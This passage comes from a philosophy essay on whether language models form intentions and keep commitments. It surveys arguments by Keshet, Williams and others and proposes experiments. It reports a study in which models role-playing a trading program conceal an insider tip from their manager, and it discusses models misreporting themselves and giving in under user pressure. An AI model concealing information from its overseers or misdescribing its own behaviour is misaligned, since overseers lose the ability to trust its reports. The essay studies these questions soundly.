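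All this evidence concerns how a model's states affect its answers, but Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no such state amounts to a commitment. He thinks an agent can commit itself only if its mental states mean something to it and it can regard its actions as its own. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer that reads 22°C, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models, because they have learned only statistical relations between pieces of text.

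He adds that random sampling may make a model look as if it is choosing, but randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result. On his view, even reasoning models don't recognise any solution as supported by reasons, though they may write out several and select the most consistent.

Keshet is right about sampling, as the number game shows. But a developer can turn sampling off, and the model will still rank some actions above others. The important question is whether this ranking changes with the reasons for and against each action. Calling the process statistical doesn't answer that question, just as calling the brain electrochemical doesn't show that people ignore reasons.

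Functionalists would object that a state is an intention if it has the right causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that the right causes and effects wouldn't by themselves make the state meaningful to the system. If he is right, an experiment that shows only what a model's states do can't refute him. But his conclusion is about moral responsibility, which requires more than intention. The cat creeping through the grass may intend to catch the bird, even though it isn't morally responsible for anything. A model could similarly have intentions without being open to blame.

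Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the words of the model that promised to stand firm had no literal meaning, so it said nothing false about itself and there is no gap between its statement and its behaviour to explain.

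Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions that several philosophical theories set for representing the world. If they are right, that would weaken Keshet's comparison with a thermometer. But representing the world is not enough for intention, since someone can represent the fact that there is no beer in the fridge without intending to buy any.

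The philosopher Iwan Williams uses the same example in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams* to explain how intentions differ from beliefs. A belief about what is in the fridge should change to match its contents, while an intention to put beer in the fridge should lead someone to change its contents. This directive function is the first of five features that he looks for in language models. The next two are that intentions can concern the distant future and can be vague, like an intention to get a well-paid job. The last two, commitment and a role in further planning, come largely from Bratman.

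One candidate Williams considers is the function vector. If you show a model "rich, poor, young, old, big, small" and then "up", it will probably continue with "down". Researchers have proposed that a pattern in its activations, the function vector, represents the task of giving opposites. This pattern seems directive, since it affects what the model writes next, and it is abstract enough to apply to many words. But it is much less like Lena's intention in other ways, since nothing in the example suggests that it would resist reconsideration or lead the model to prepare for a task next week.

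In the abstract of his paper, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams concludes that language models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. In the interview, he doubts that there is a clean yes-or-no answer to whether models have intentions. His approach seems better than Keshet's for interpreting experiments, because a model could show one feature of intention and lack another. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are more sceptical about looking for such representations. They think matching internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile a method, and that researchers should start from behaviour.

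### The assistant as a character

Another view is that a model's statements about itself belong to a character. The model infers what sort of speaker would have produced the text so far, and continues as that speaker would. On this view, it writes "I won't give in" because a helpful assistant would say that. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models describe assistants in general. It also fits the finding by Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that models detect planted thoughts best when they speak as the assistant developers have trained them to be.

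If the assistant is a character, its goals should explain what it does. Shkolnikov tested this with a story in which a trading program called Alpha trades on a secret tip and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. He told some models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. This made Gemma 12 percentage points more inclined to hide the tip when hiding it protected Alpha's profits. It also made Gemma 3 points more inclined to hide the tip when hiding it would lose the profits, although a character who cared only about profit should have become less inclined to do so. For Qwen, the figures were 9 and 4 points.

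Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, partly because his checks suggested that the models hadn't reliably understood the payoffs. In another version, he told the models that Alpha was fictional and that he would score their own performance separately. Both Alpha's profits and the model's score affected the answers, though the score mattered more. The character's goal therefore didn't fully explain the models' behaviour. The behaviour didn't reveal a goal of the model's own either, because Shkolnikov had supplied both goals.

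Accounts like Bilgrami's and McGeer's suggest a different test, which is whether a system can hold itself to what it has said. The model that gave in over chemistry might apologise when the user quotes its promise back. A model can easily apologise, so it matters more whether it stands firm the next time she pushes. It may do so while the promise and the apology remain in the conversation, but in a new conversation with no record of them, it has no earlier promise to keep.

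A company can keep a promise after everyone who made it has left, because it has records and people whose job is to act on them. A developer could do something similar for a model by recording its lapses and retraining it. But the developer would then be the one holding the model to its word, and users would have good reason to complain to the developer. Keshet also thinks responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use these systems.

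### Diagnosing the gap

Lena may have failed to resign because she was insincere, was wrong about herself, was weak-willed, changed her mind or never formed the intention. Any of these could also explain why the model gave in, but so could random sampling, which doesn't apply to Lena. If a model gives standing firm a probability of 80% and giving in a probability of 20%, sampling will make it give in about one time in five, even if nothing about the model changes.

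Shkolnikov found lapses of this kind with simple factual questions. For example, he asked whether a log that listed seven warnings had more than five. Even when the models favoured the true answer, sampling sometimes produced the false one. Where the sampling rules allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. Researchers can check for this by reading the probabilities before the program picks a token.

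If the model strongly favoured giving in, it may have been wrong about itself. Blandfort and Pawar's results make this likely, since the model's promise probably reflected how assistants are supposed to behave. To be insincere, the model would also have to favour the false statement for its effect on the user. Shkolnikov looked for such an effect by varying what Amy knew. When Amy didn't already know about the tip, Gemma was 33 percentage points more inclined to hide it, and Qwen 13 points. When he phrased the questions negatively, the difference fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

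A researcher could vary the user's knowledge in the same way. If the model stopped promising to stand firm once it learned that she had seen its record, that would suggest it had been trying to mislead her. But it might also have stopped because hearing about the record taught it something about itself. Blandfort and Pawar offered incentives and still couldn't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

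The model might also have changed its mind. Someone's insistence that an answer is wrong can be a reason to check it, especially if she seems to know the subject. The model may have had a good reason to change its answer if she gave an argument, but it had very little reason if she only repeated herself.

Calling the model weak-willed assumes more than any of these explanations does. The model can give up a resolution only if it has one, and acting against its own judgement is weakness only if it acts intentionally. Someone who sneezes during a concert against her better judgement isn't weak-willed, because sneezing isn't intentional. Both kinds of weakness require an agent that can have intentions, so we can't use weakness of will to show that a model has them. We would first have to show that its lapse was weakness and not just inconsistency.

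### An experiment to look for an intention

The test described earlier, which compares a model's own decision with a forecast and with another player's decision, could provide the missing evidence. Suppose a model has to deliver a parcel to either a northern or a southern depot, which are equally far away and pay the same. Researchers ask it to decide, and use only cases in which it gives each depot a probability of about 50%. A program then picks the answer at random, and the choice stays in the conversation.

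Chance determines which depot the model chooses, so the runs that choose north are no different beforehand from the runs that choose south, whereas people who decide to go swimming already differ from people who don't. The researchers are interested only in the effects of the choice, so they don't need to assume that the model had already chosen a depot before it answered.

In a second group of conversations, the researchers give the model a forecast that it will go north, worded as closely as possible to the decision. In a third, they tell it that another courier has decided to go north. Before the model sets off, they raise the pay at the southern depot by a little or a lot. The following invented figures show how often three systems might still go north.

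| System | Slightly more pay, after deciding | Slightly more pay, after a forecast | Much more pay, after deciding | Much more pay, after a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has something like an intention | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Follows whichever depot the text mentions | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Works out the best option afresh | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Only the first system both treats its own decision differently from a forecast and gives it up when there is a good reason. The third pattern would be weaker evidence against intentions than it looks, because people keep to their plans partly to avoid the effort of reconsidering, and comparing two rates of pay takes a model very little effort.

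The researchers should therefore also test whether the decision affects the model's preparations. Suppose the rules, which the model can read, require a permit for deliveries to the north. If, after deciding to go north, the model applies for a permit without a reminder and turns down another job that would clash with the trip, its decision is guiding its planning. This behaviour would be hard to explain as a tendency to repeat the word "north".

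Researchers could also use Lindsey's method of inserting words into a model's output. Suppose the model's reasoning clearly favours the southern depot, and the researchers then insert "I'll go north" as its decision. If the model rejects this and goes south, its earlier reasoning still influences what it does. If it applies for the northern permit without objection, a decision inserted by someone else binds it as firmly as one it reached by reasoning. The test would reveal nothing if the depots were evenly matched, because an inserted "north" would leave the model in exactly the same state as a "north" that the program happened to pick.

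If a model did well on these tests, researchers could look for weakness of will. After the model had decided to go north and prepared for the trip, a user with no authority over the delivery would repeatedly tell it to go south, without giving a reason. Just before it set off, the researchers would record how likely it was to choose each depot. In separate copies of the conversation, they would ask which depot it ought to go to. A model that strongly favoured going south, while still answering that it ought to go north, would look weak-willed. The evidence would be stronger if the model also returned to its plan when reminded of it and asked the user to stop pressing. If it answered that it now ought to go south, it would have changed its mind, perhaps too easily.

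Those copies carry the same risk as the number game, because asking the model where it ought to go might create the judgement the researchers want to find. They would need to word the question in several ways and ask it both before and after the user began to insist. They could also look for activations that predict the answer before anyone asks, then alter those activations to see whether the model's preparations change too.
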